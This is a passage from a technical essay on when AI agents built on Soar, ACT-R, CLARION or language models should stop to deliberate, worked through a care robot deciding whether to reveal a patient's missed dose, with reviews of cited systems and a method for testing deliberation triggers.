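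*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes several systems that act on their own uncertainty. One of them, KnowNo, decides when to ask for help by using a conformal set, which is a set of options chosen to contain the right one with a specified frequency. To build such a set, a designer could take 99 past cases with known answers, note the score the model gave each right answer, and use the tenth-lowest score as a threshold. In a new case of the same kind, the options that score at least this much will include the right one at least 90% of the time.

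Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If TELL scores 0.51 and KEEP SILENT scores 0.49, both options pass, so the robot asks for help. If TELL scores 0.80 and the rest score below 0.3, it acts. The threshold has a firmer basis than an arbitrary margin, but the 90% guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If patients ask for secrecy in only 5% of cases, the set could leave out the right option in every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Like calibration, this method needs past cases with agreed answers.

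The builder can require a "checked" mark before any rule carries out TELL. Without that mark, Soar selects TELL but can't apply it, so an operator no-change impasse arises. The agent reviews the action in the substate and either returns the mark or prohibits TELL. This review happens even when the model was completely confident, which the other methods can't guarantee. It slows every action it applies to, so the builder should reserve it for actions that the robot can't undo. The agent must also see the original request during the review. If it sees only the model's summary, "report a missed dose to the nurse", it can't know that the patient asked for secrecy.

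### Language models inside CLARION, Soar and ACT-R

Researchers have combined language models with Soar, ACT-R and CLARION, mostly to give the architectures more knowledge rather than to decide when they should deliberate.

In Sun's 2025 design for CLARION, the language models on the implicit level and the symbolic rules on the explicit level communicate in ordinary language. In one of his examples, somebody asks an agent in an unfamiliar house for a knife. The explicit level finds no relevant knowledge and prompts the language model, which suggests thinking about the problem. The action-centred subsystem then passes the question to the reasoning subsystem. The rules there also find nothing, but the language model suggests trying the kitchen. The agent goes there and repeats the process to narrow down the search.

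So one of the levels still has to select deliberation, and a model that confidently recommends TELL gives the care robot no reason to deliberate. Sun's design chooses at random between using the rules and prompting the language model, so a robot that follows its rule about keeping confidences may never detect that the model would have recommended a different action.

The reasoning subsystem is a better place for a trigger because it keeps the answers from both levels. Sun allows a language model or a logical inference engine to integrate them afterwards. A language model might merge TELL and KEEP SILENT into one plausible answer, whereas an inference engine could detect the contradiction. In Sun's design, the agent also reflects on what it did right and wrong, but only at the end of a series of actions, which is too late to stop it from revealing a secret. Sun suggests that an agent that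 can't repeat a task in the real world may be able to practise in a simulated one.

In this version, language models can also activate the agent's drives, set its goals, estimate its rewards and reflect on its performance. Sun envisages separately tuned models for these functions, but if they all start from the same model, they may make the same mistakes. He illustrates the design with worked examples but reports no experiments.

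In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use language models to write Soar's rules. One model, the generator, turns a problem description into rules. Soar runs them, and a second model, the critic, uses the record of the run to suggest improvements. The generator then writes rules again, with the best earlier rules as examples. The test set contained 100 water-jug problems, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug.

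| Problems | Hand-written rules | Qwen given one example | NL2GenSym with Gemini | NL2GenSym with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 100% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Medium (25) | 100% | 72% | 92% | 92% |
| Hard (30) | 47% | 47% | 77% | 87% |
| Three jugs (20) | 100% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| All | 84% | 66% | 86% | 91% |
| Average decision cycles | 27,019 | 20,670 | 14 | 16 |

The fall in decision cycles is large, but it is measured against hand-written rules that were deliberately basic. NL2GenSym refined its rules over repeated attempts and used 1.76 to 1.98 times the minimum number of cycles. The hand-written rules solved more problems in every category except the hard ones, where many runs reached the limit of 500,000 cycles. The benefit of the critic is fairly clear, since the success rate fell by 23 percentage points without it.

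The details of the rules matter more than these totals to someone building a trigger. In the sample rule that Yuan and colleagues print, the proposal to fill a jug carries the symbols "+=", which mean acceptable and indifferent in Soar. A language model that learned from such examples might mark TELL and KEEP SILENT as indifferent too, and the robot would then choose between them at random. The critic also receives a record of every impasse, and its task is to reduce the number of decision cycles. Deliberation uses cycles, so the critic could remove impasses that the care robot needs. Soar can confirm that a jug contains 1 litre, but the critic would have no comparable test for whether the robot should have kept a secret.

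The group of James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird uses language models as a source of knowledge for Soar agents. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022), a simulated office robot learns new tasks from human instruction, its own search and experience, and a language model's responses. In the group's later method, STARS, the agent retrieves a range of responses from the language model and evaluates them before using any. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2023) reports that STARS achieved 77–94% task completion without human oversight and 100% with it. The person overseeing the agent mostly confirmed or rejected responses it had already vetted, instead of giving full instructions.

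This arrangement suits impasses better than having a model score every option, because a Soar agent could consult the language model inside a substate, after its own preferences had failed to settle the choice. The model would then help to resolve the impasse without preventing it. The difference between 77–94% and 100% also suggests that a human check caught errors that the agent's own evaluation missed, although it is much easier to tell whether a task is complete than whether a confidence has been respected. Laird, Wray and colleagues have also proposed training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a Soar agent's own experience as it acts. Using the transformers' predictions as numeric preferences could suppress ties, whereas placing the predictions in working memory would still let the agent's rules check them.

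Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive LLMs*, work in the opposite direction and transfer ACT-R's decisions into a language model. Their system, LLM-ACTR, decides which of two production line stages to shorten in order to speed up assembly while keeping defects low. They first wrote an ACT-R model with 18 rules, which can use a novice, intermediate or expert strategy and learns from rewards and penalties. Over 2,012 simulated decisions, its strategy improved by an average of 0.086 levels per trial on a scale from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert). They then converted records of its decisions into numbers, added them to a language model's final layers and trained the combined system to predict the choice.

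Wu and colleagues report that LLM-ACTR outperformed language models that only reasoned step by step in writing. (Their printed learning equation is worth checking before rebuilding the system, because it adds the old utility where ACT-R subtracts it. Taken literally, a positive utility would grow even with a reward of 0.) But the system passes on ACT-R's decisions, and ACT-R has no impasses, so a builder could recover at most a measure of uncertainty. If an ACT-R care robot chose TELL in 80% of its simulated runs, a model trained on the records could learn to give TELL a probability of about 0.8, which a rule could then compare with a margin.

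The experiments in this work concern water jugs, robot tasks and a production line. None of them tests a hybrid on a moral choice, so their success rates are not direct evidence of how the care robot would handle its patient's secret.

### What language agents kept from the older architectures

Fan and Lan compared ten older cognitive architectures with eight general frameworks for language agents and 42 specialised systems, using a set of sources fixed on 26 July 2026. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. For each mechanism, they asked what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the result affects later behaviour. This is more informative than asking whether a system has "planning" or "reflection", since systems that share a label can work quite differently.

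They found that separate systems reproduce most parts of Soar's response to an impasse:

- PALADIN classifies errors in the use of tools and retrieves a way to recover.
- Shepherd lets an agent branch off from its current state and go back.
- AgentHER and Reflexion change later behaviour after a failure.

But none of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed combines all three steps of opening a protected workspace for a specific type of impasse, returning the result in a defined form, and storing it with the conditions that made it valid. They warn that if these steps aren't connected, a recovery step can change the agent's situation before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, and a stored lesson may not record when it is safe to reuse. The care robot's rule about silence had the second problem, because it didn't mention the drug.

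PALADIN also differs from Soar in that it responds to an action that went wrong, whereas a Soar tie arises before the agent acts. If the care robot successfully sends its message to the nurse, an error detector is not triggered. The closest modern counterpart to a tie is therefore a trigger based on uncertainty. GraSP, for example, calibrates its confidence in its stored skills against their past success rates, and switches to a more flexible method of reasoning and acting when that confidence is low. This approach seems well suited to routine work, where success is easy to record.

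The review's finding is useful but provisional, because only one person coded the systems and Fan and Lan don't claim to have found every relevant one. They treat the idea that copying Soar's full sequence would improve performance as only a hypothesis. It would fail if the agent often misdiagnosed the problem or kept repeating the same failures.

### A learned moral judge with explicit constraints

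The hybrids above learn about tasks, but a model can also learn moral judgment directly. Researchers trained Delphi, a language model, on people's moral judgments of everyday situations, and its hybrid version adds explicit moral constraints to the learned verdicts. Whether an impasse could arise in such a design depends on how the builder combines the verdicts with the constraints.

Suppose the learned judge's verdict favors TELL, but an explicit constraint counts against breaking a confidence. If the constraint acts as a prohibition, Soar removes TELL and considers the remaining options without deliberating. If the constraint instead ranks KEEP SILENT above TELL, the verdict ranks TELL above KEEP SILENT, and there are no other options, Soar reaches a conflict. A preference suits constraints that have exceptions, while a prohibition suits acts that should never happen, where the builder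 presumably doesn't want the robot to reopen the question.

Like two hand-written bans, two constraints written as prohibitions can also conflict and leave ASK as the only candidate. A builder who wants to see the conflict should add a separate rule that records which constraints applied.

A less obvious source of conflict is the learned judge itself, because the same act can have several fair descriptions. The judge might give "protecting a patient's health" 0.9 in favour and "betraying a patient's confidence" 0.8 against, when both describe TELL. Adding these verdicts would hide the disagreement, as it does with weighted duties. If the system keeps them separate, a rule can detect strong support on both sides and withhold any preference, so that Soar reaches a tie. This seems the most promising place for a trigger, since it can reveal a conflict that nobody wrote a constraint for. However,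 it depends on where the descriptions come from, because if the same model writes them and describes TELL only as protecting the patient, its verdicts will all agree.

The system also needs a way to decide when a constraint applies. Whether the robot's message "breaks a confidence" may depend on whether the patient already agreed to share information with the nursing staff. If a learned classifier gives a probability of 0.5 that the message breaks a confidence, the builder shouldn't round it to yes or no. A rule could treat any probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.8 as an open question and require the robot to resolve it before acting.

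### Models that decide how long to reason

Some current language models automatically adjust how much they reason before answering. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a learned router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. A system like this already has a trigger for deliberation, which raises the question of why a builder should add an impasse.

The learned trigger has the advantage that it can respond to features no programmer listed. The words "please don't tell the nurse" might prompt longer reasoning even if nobody wrote a rule about confidences. To deliberate in this case, Soar would need that rule, or at least a second option that was not ranked below the first. Training can also teach a model to spend little time on easy questions, whereas Soar deliberates over every tie.

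But the learned trigger doesn't label the reason deliberation started. When Soar signals a conflict, a monitor can read the type of impasse and which options clash. When a model simply reasons for longer, the extra length doesn't show whether it has detected a clash of duties or is calculating how many tablets are missing. The reasoning may mention a conflict, but a monitor has to interpret free text, which doesn't necessarily show what made the model continue.

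The model's decision to stop reasoning is just as hard to inspect. If developers reward correct answers and penalise length, the model learns to reason for longer where that improved its results in training. If it confidently and wrongly chose TELL, it would learn to deliberate in such cases only if somebody marked the answer as wrong. Otherwise it may learn to answer them faster, much as a bad repair in subtraction can become a standing rule.

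It is also debatable whether longer reasoning by the same model counts as a separate check. Sun argues that a language model could perform well on reasoning tasks using only intuition, because trained people can also have accurate intuitions about logic or mathematics. That argument is hard to settle and may not need settling for the care robot. If the model starts with a one-sided picture of the case, more reasoning could correct it or produce a longer defence of the same answer.

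A builder can combine the two kinds of trigger. The model could control how long it reasons but would have to return a structured report listing each option, the considerations for and against it, and any facts it couldn't establish. Rules would convert the report into preferences, and separate rules would add the patient's request and the drug's risk directly from the robot's records. Soar could then reach an impasse even when the report clearly favored one option, if the rules covered the consideration the model had missed.

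## Testing whether deliberation starts when it should

When a robot should deliberate but no impasse occurs, counting impasses won't reveal the failure. The builder therefore has to run the robot on cases that people have already labelled as needing deliberation or not, and look for the ones where it should have deliberated but didn't.

### Labelling the cases in advance

Two reviewers should independently label each case as needing deliberation or not, before anyone runs it and without seeing the robot's rules. They can label a case as needing deliberation if serious considerations favour different options, or if a fact the robot could find out might change what it ought to do. The reviewers don't have to agree on whether the robot should tell the nurse, only on whether it should think first. If they can't agree on that, the builder should report the case separately.

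Somebody other than the author of the rules should write the cases, since an author who forgot about confidences once will probably forget them again. A list of conflict types also helps. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, give three broad types:

- **Unsatisfiability:** the constraints contradict each other or appeal to values with no common measure. One rule requires TELL and another forbids it.
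- **Mutual exclusivity:** the constraints are compatible in principle, but no available action satisfies them all. Two patients need the robot at the same moment.
- **Uncertainty:** the agent lacks a fact or can't predict an outcome. The robot doesn't know whether the patient understands the risk.

A builder who thinks of moral conflict as a clash between principles may leave out mutual exclusivity, where meeting one demand rules out meeting another. In one of Jones and colleagues' scenarios, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and an autonomous patrol ship can protect only one. All four demands come from the same duty, so ranking the duties doesn't help the patrol ship choose.

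Some test cases should come in pairs that differ by one fact, such as whether the patient skipped a vitamin or a heart drug. If deliberation starts in both cases or in neither, the trigger probably isn't responding to the risk.

The cases should also include irrelevant details, because a real patient may mention a skipped dose in the middle of a story about the weekend. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) places morally relevant features among such details to check whether cases without them make language models look more competent than they are. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 cases and added unrelated stories, details or chat histories to them. These additions often changed how many moral features the eight models listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning, as measured automatically.

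This is encouraging for a robot that uses a language model to describe its situation. But a model that misses the request for secrecy in both the clean and the noisy version would also look stable. A list might also still count as similar after losing an item that the trigger needed.

### Recording why the trigger fired

The log should cover every case, including those in which nothing happened. In their review, Fan and Lan describe each mechanism as a chain of the state it uses, the trigger, the control action, the change of state and what the system learns. Log entries can follow the same template. For the care robot, an entry might contain the missed dose and the request for secrecy, a conflict between TELL and KEEP SILENT, a substate, a preference for ASK, and the conditions of any learned rule. The log should also list all the options and their scores. The test program can record ACT-R's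 utilities even though, as Laird explains, the agent's own rules can't read them.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) built a trigger that outputs the reason it fired. A fast model plays the video game Doom, and a slower reasoning model takes over when any of five conditions is met: the fast model's output has been uncertain for three decisions in a row, the player has barely moved, several commands have failed, the fast model keeps repeating one command, or the player has reached no new areas.

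Scoring depends on why the robot deliberates. If it deliberates in the heart-drug case only because it can't choose between two corridors, the builder should count the case as silent.

The builder should also reset the robot between cases. Otherwise, a rule learned in the first case may suppress deliberation in the second, and the result will depend on the order of the cases. A separate run with the rules the robot has learned over several months of work would show how much learning has changed when deliberation starts.

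### Four causes of silent cases

| Cause | What the log shows | How to confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules proposed only one option | A single candidate | Add the missing option by hand and run the case again | Always propose a fixed set of options, including ASK and calling a human |
| The robot didn't represent a relevant feature | No entry for it in working memory | Enter the fact by hand and run the case again | Add the feature, and a sensor if necessary, with a rule that uses it |
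| A stored rule answered | The deciding preference came from a learned rule | Disable the rule and run the case again | Delete the rule and correct the reasoning that produced it |
| A number settled the choice | Several options remained until the scores decided | Withhold the scores and run the case again | Keep the scores as facts and rank options only when they differ by a margin |

Each repair can create new problems. If the rules always propose TELL, KEEP SILENT and ASK but never compare them, Soar will reach a tie over every request, even trivial ones. The builder then has to add rules to settle the routine cases.

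A missing feature is probably the hardest cause to find, because facts the robot never represented don't appear in the log. So the reviewers should write down the relevant facts when they label each case. If the builder enters a missing fact by hand and the trigger still doesn't fire, no rule uses that fact, and a new sensor alone wouldn't help.

Jones and colleagues simulated how leaving out a relevant fact affects an agent's choices. In 1,000 runs of the pirate scenario, the patrol ship chose which attack to stop by combining each merchant ship's ransom value with the chance of arriving in time. In one variation, two merchant ships could defend themselves with water cannons, but the patrol ship's estimates left this out. It avoided less ransom than it would have with the cannons included, because it sometimes protected ships that didn't need help. The calculation still produced a best choice,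 and nothing in it indicated that a fact was missing.

Stored rules are meant to prevent deliberation, so it isn't always an error when one does. If the earlier deliberation considered everything relevant to the present case, the robot doesn't need to repeat it, and the reviewers should change the label for the run with learned rules.

In ACT-R, noisy utilities settle every choice between matching rules, so the fourth cause will seem to explain almost every case unless the builder checks the other three first. A case can also have several causes, so it makes sense to repair a missing feature first, then a missing option, then a stored rule and finally a number, and to run the case again after each repair.

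Some silent cases fit none of the four causes. In Soar, TELL and KEEP SILENT can eliminate each other, so ASK wins by default. The fix is to have each duty rank all the options.

### A test with 100 cases

Suppose 20 of 100 constructed cases need deliberation. The trigger fires in 15 cases, and 12 of those are among the 20.

| | Needs deliberation | Doesn't need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 12 | 3 | 15 |
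| Trigger doesn't fire | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision, the share of firings that occur in cases needing deliberation, is 12 ÷ 15 = 80%. Recall, the share of cases needing deliberation in which the trigger fires, is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. The trigger is right in 89 cases overall, only 9 more than the 80 that a trigger that never fired would get right.

The eight silent cases could have very different causes in two robots with exactly these totals:

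| Cause | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Only one option | 2 | 1 |
| Missing feature | 4 | 1 |
| Stored rule | 1 | 0 |
| Number | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the builder adds a margin to the scores, and this fixes every case in which a number settled the choice. Robot B's recall rises from 60% to 90%, but Robot A's rises only from 60% to 65%. Robot A mostly needs better information about its patients, which no change to the margin will provide. The overall rate doesn't reveal this difference because it was the same for both robots before the change.

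These figures are also imprecise. With 12 successes in 20 cases, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 36% to 81%. If only one case has a particular cause, that is a reason to write more cases like it. Bailo found that even 130 questions were too few to rank two versions of a fast model by how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as a larger test reversed the order.

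Precision will probably fall on a real ward. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 requests need deliberation. At the same rates, the trigger would catch six of them and also fire on about 37 of the other 990, so precision would drop to 14%.

The builder should compare the trigger with one that fires equally often but at random. Fifteen random firings would catch three of the 20 cases on average, so a trigger that catches 12 is clearly doing better than chance. Bailo made this comparison on 600 Doom decisions. Handing the least confident 30% of one fast model's decisions to the reasoning model raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, 15 percentage points higher than handing over a random 30%. With two slightly more accurate fast models, choosing decisions by confidence worked no better than choosing them at random.

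The successful model's confidence mainly reflected the kind of situation. It was high in fights, which the model handled well, and low at exits, which it handled badly. Within a given kind of situation, its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A care robot whose confidence followed this pattern might deliberate over all medication requests or none, so the builder should also calculate recall separately for each kind of request.

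### What happens after the trigger fires

The next check is whether deliberation changed the choice. If a robot uses a learned model, the builder can record its ready response before deliberation starts and compare it with the final choice. A Soar tie has no such response, so the builder needs a substitute, such as a random pick from the tied options.

Reviewers should then judge whether each change was an improvement, without knowing which choice came first. If the robot changed its choice in seven of the 15 deliberations, and reviewers judged five of the new choices better and two worse, the net gain is three. Reviewers may disagree about moral cases, and the builder should report the changes they disagree about separately.

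More thought can make choices worse. In an experiment reported in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), language models recognised that a question had no determinate answer in 77.1% of trials when they answered directly, but in only 62.1% with the longest assigned reasoning. On control questions, longer reasoning made almost no difference. This is worrying for the care robot, which sometimes should conclude that it can't settle a matter and should call a human.

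*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) describes models that start with the correct answer and then reason toward a wrong one. It also found that overthinking increased with the number of options, even when most were distractors, which is a reason to keep the robot's fixed set of options short. According to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), reasoning models often reach a correct answer long before they stop reasoning. A builder could therefore record the robot's preferred option at several points during deliberation to see whether it abandons good choices.

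Another control keeps the trigger but replaces deliberation with a fixed response. When Bailo replaced the reasoning model with a fixed command to explore, the player covered as much of the map and opened slightly more doors, but died 2.7 times per game instead of 1.3. The player never reached the exit with either version, and with only three games per version, the difference in deaths could be chance. For the care robot, the fixed response could be to choose ASK whenever the trigger fires. If that works as well as deliberation, the builder could use the simpler system.

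*Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost of deliberation in a system that detects when one speaker hands over to another:

total cost ≈ C₁ + r × C₂

C₁ is the time the fast process takes, r is how often it calls the slow process, and C₂ is the time each call takes. If the care robot's quick checks take 5 seconds in total over the 100 cases and each deliberation takes 20 seconds, the total with 15 deliberations is 305 seconds. A more sensitive trigger that fired 50 times would take 1,005 seconds, which may be acceptable if it catches the eight silent cases.

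The situation can also change during deliberation. In the versions of Bailo's system that committed to the reasoning model's plans, a typical plan took effect 6 to 29 seconds after the game moment it responded to. The log should record how old the robot's information is when it acts, and the robot should recheck the important facts before sending a message it can't take back.

Finally, the log should record what the system did when it reached the time limit. In one version of Bailo's system, 9 of 16 attempts at reasoning exceeded their budget, and the model then answered without reasoning. Counting such attempts as completed deliberations would be misleading. If two of the care robot's 12 justified deliberations ended this way, it completed its deliberation in only 10 of the 20 cases that needed it.

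Deliberation can also start when it should and still fail for lack of information. Bailo's game reported that a door was closed but not whether it was locked. The reasoning model had information that some doors need keys, and after 17 of 25 failures at closed doors it inferred that it needed one. It decided only once to open the door. More time to deliberate wouldn't have revealed whether the door was locked.

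### Events that the designers did not foresee

All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the case. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, consider situations outside the assumptions behind an agent's design and give three examples of self-driving systems:

- A car that learned to drive at ordinary speeds has to go much faster than 100 mph. It understands the situation but has no recommended action.
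- A lane-following system that has never encountered snow drives on a snowy road. Its camera picks up relevant information, but it has no suitable features for interpreting it.
- A car near a volcano can't distinguish lava from rocks, so it plans a route around both in the same way.

In Soar, the lack of a recommended action would produce an impasse. Snow and lava on the road might not produce one, because the agent could misperceive the road and still have a clear preference. A care robot has the same problem if it can't tell that a patient is confused, since it may treat the patient's request for secrecy as an informed decision.

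Wray and colleagues propose adding appraisals, which in the psychology of emotion are quick, general assessments of a situation. Appraisals include how novel, urgent or pleasant the situation is, whether it helps the agent's goals, how much control the agent has and whether norms are at stake. The agent would use them to choose how to decide, for example by acting quickly when the situation is urgent and threatening, and exploring or reflecting when it is calmer.

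Appraisals could start deliberation even when one option is clearly ahead. If the care robot recognised that revealing a secret involves an important norm, it could stop to deliberate even if every preference favoured TELL. But someone still has to specify how it recognises this, and an appraisal based on the same incomplete information as the preferences may miss the same fact.

Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements, including coping with a new situation the first time it occurs and adapting to the time available. They hypothesize that combining appraisals with reasoning about the agent's own reasoning would meet all eight, but have not implemented the combination. They say researchers need new methods for generating unforeseen events. In the meantime, a builder could hide a feature or sensor from a working robot and see whether any trigger starts deliberation.

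Laird and colleagues' 2025 proposal to add metacognition (reasoning about one's own thinking) to the Common Model of Cognition relies more on signals from inside the agent. Besides reports of success, failure and confidence, memory could return a partial answer or signal that it probably holds an answer it hasn't retrieved. Perception could signal surprise or an unrecognisable part of a scene, and working memory could include an assessment of how desirable the situation is. Sigma, an architecture related to Soar, already has something similar to this assessment, but Soar and ACT-R don't.

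The proposal also lets a person's comment start a review of past reasoning. In one example, an instructor tells a robot to improve the way it puts food in a refrigerator. The robot recalls its actions from episodic memory, finds that it closed and reopened the door between items, and learns to leave it open. A nurse's complaint could make the care robot review a breach of confidence that caused no impasse. The review would come too late to protect the patient, but it might reveal a case that the builder's tests had missed.

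Like the appraisals, these signals were proposed without a test. Soar's *Publications* page lists a follow-up paper on metacognition in the Common Model as in press for 2026. A builder who implemented either set of signals could run the same 100 cases, log each signal as a separate reason, and count how many of the eight silent cases each signal caught and how many unnecessary deliberations it added.
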